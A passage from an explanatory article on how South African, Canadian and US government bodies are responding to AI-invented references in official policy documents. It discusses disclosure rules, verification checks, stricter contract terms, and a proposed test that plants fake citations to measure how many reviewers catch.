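Malatsi's department says it now enforces an internal policy on responsible AI use and will review how it develops policies. Malatsi told MPs that staff must disclose when they have used AI, and that the department also needs its own checks for cases in which they don't. The checks matter more than the disclosure rule, because nobody had disclosed any use of AI in the draft, and a disclosure rule alone would have missed the six references.

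Home Affairs promised to add "AI checks and declarations" to its approval process. It also hired a law firm to review every policy document the department has produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026), the home affairs minister, Leon Schreiber, said that all ministers from his party, the Democratic Alliance, would require AI verification before approving policies. He also said he would ask Cabinet to extend this to the whole government.

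Canada's government has changed its tender documents since the Deloitte report. Companies must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and officials can assess the risks before or after they award a contract. Disclosure helps the buyer decide what to check, but a company could disclose everything and still deliver a report with invented sources. A stricter contract would require the company to supply a copy of each source, or a working link, and to mark the passage that supports the claim. The buyer could then check a random sample before paying the last instalment. The instructions for tax officers in Gujarat are closer to this standard because they require officers to check each ruling against an official source.

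None of these announcements includes evidence that the new duties work, and the US experience is discouraging. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., chaired the commission that produced the report on children's health. A year after that report was corrected, his department published the funding notices that cited apparently invented studies. Different staff may have written the notices, but if the department introduced a check after the correction, it failed to catch these citations.

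If Home Affairs publishes the law firm's findings, the public could see how many invented references got through in each year before the new checks. A later review could count how many still do. A fall would not prove that the checks caused it, because newer models with search tools invent far fewer references than older ones did.

A department could test its checks by planting invented references in a few drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. If it plants 20 among 400 real ones, and the reviewers flag 18 of them along with 12 real ones, they have caught 90% of the invented references and wrongly questioned 3% of the real ones. Some of the planted references would have to name real authors and journals, like those that three editors had to disown in South Africa.
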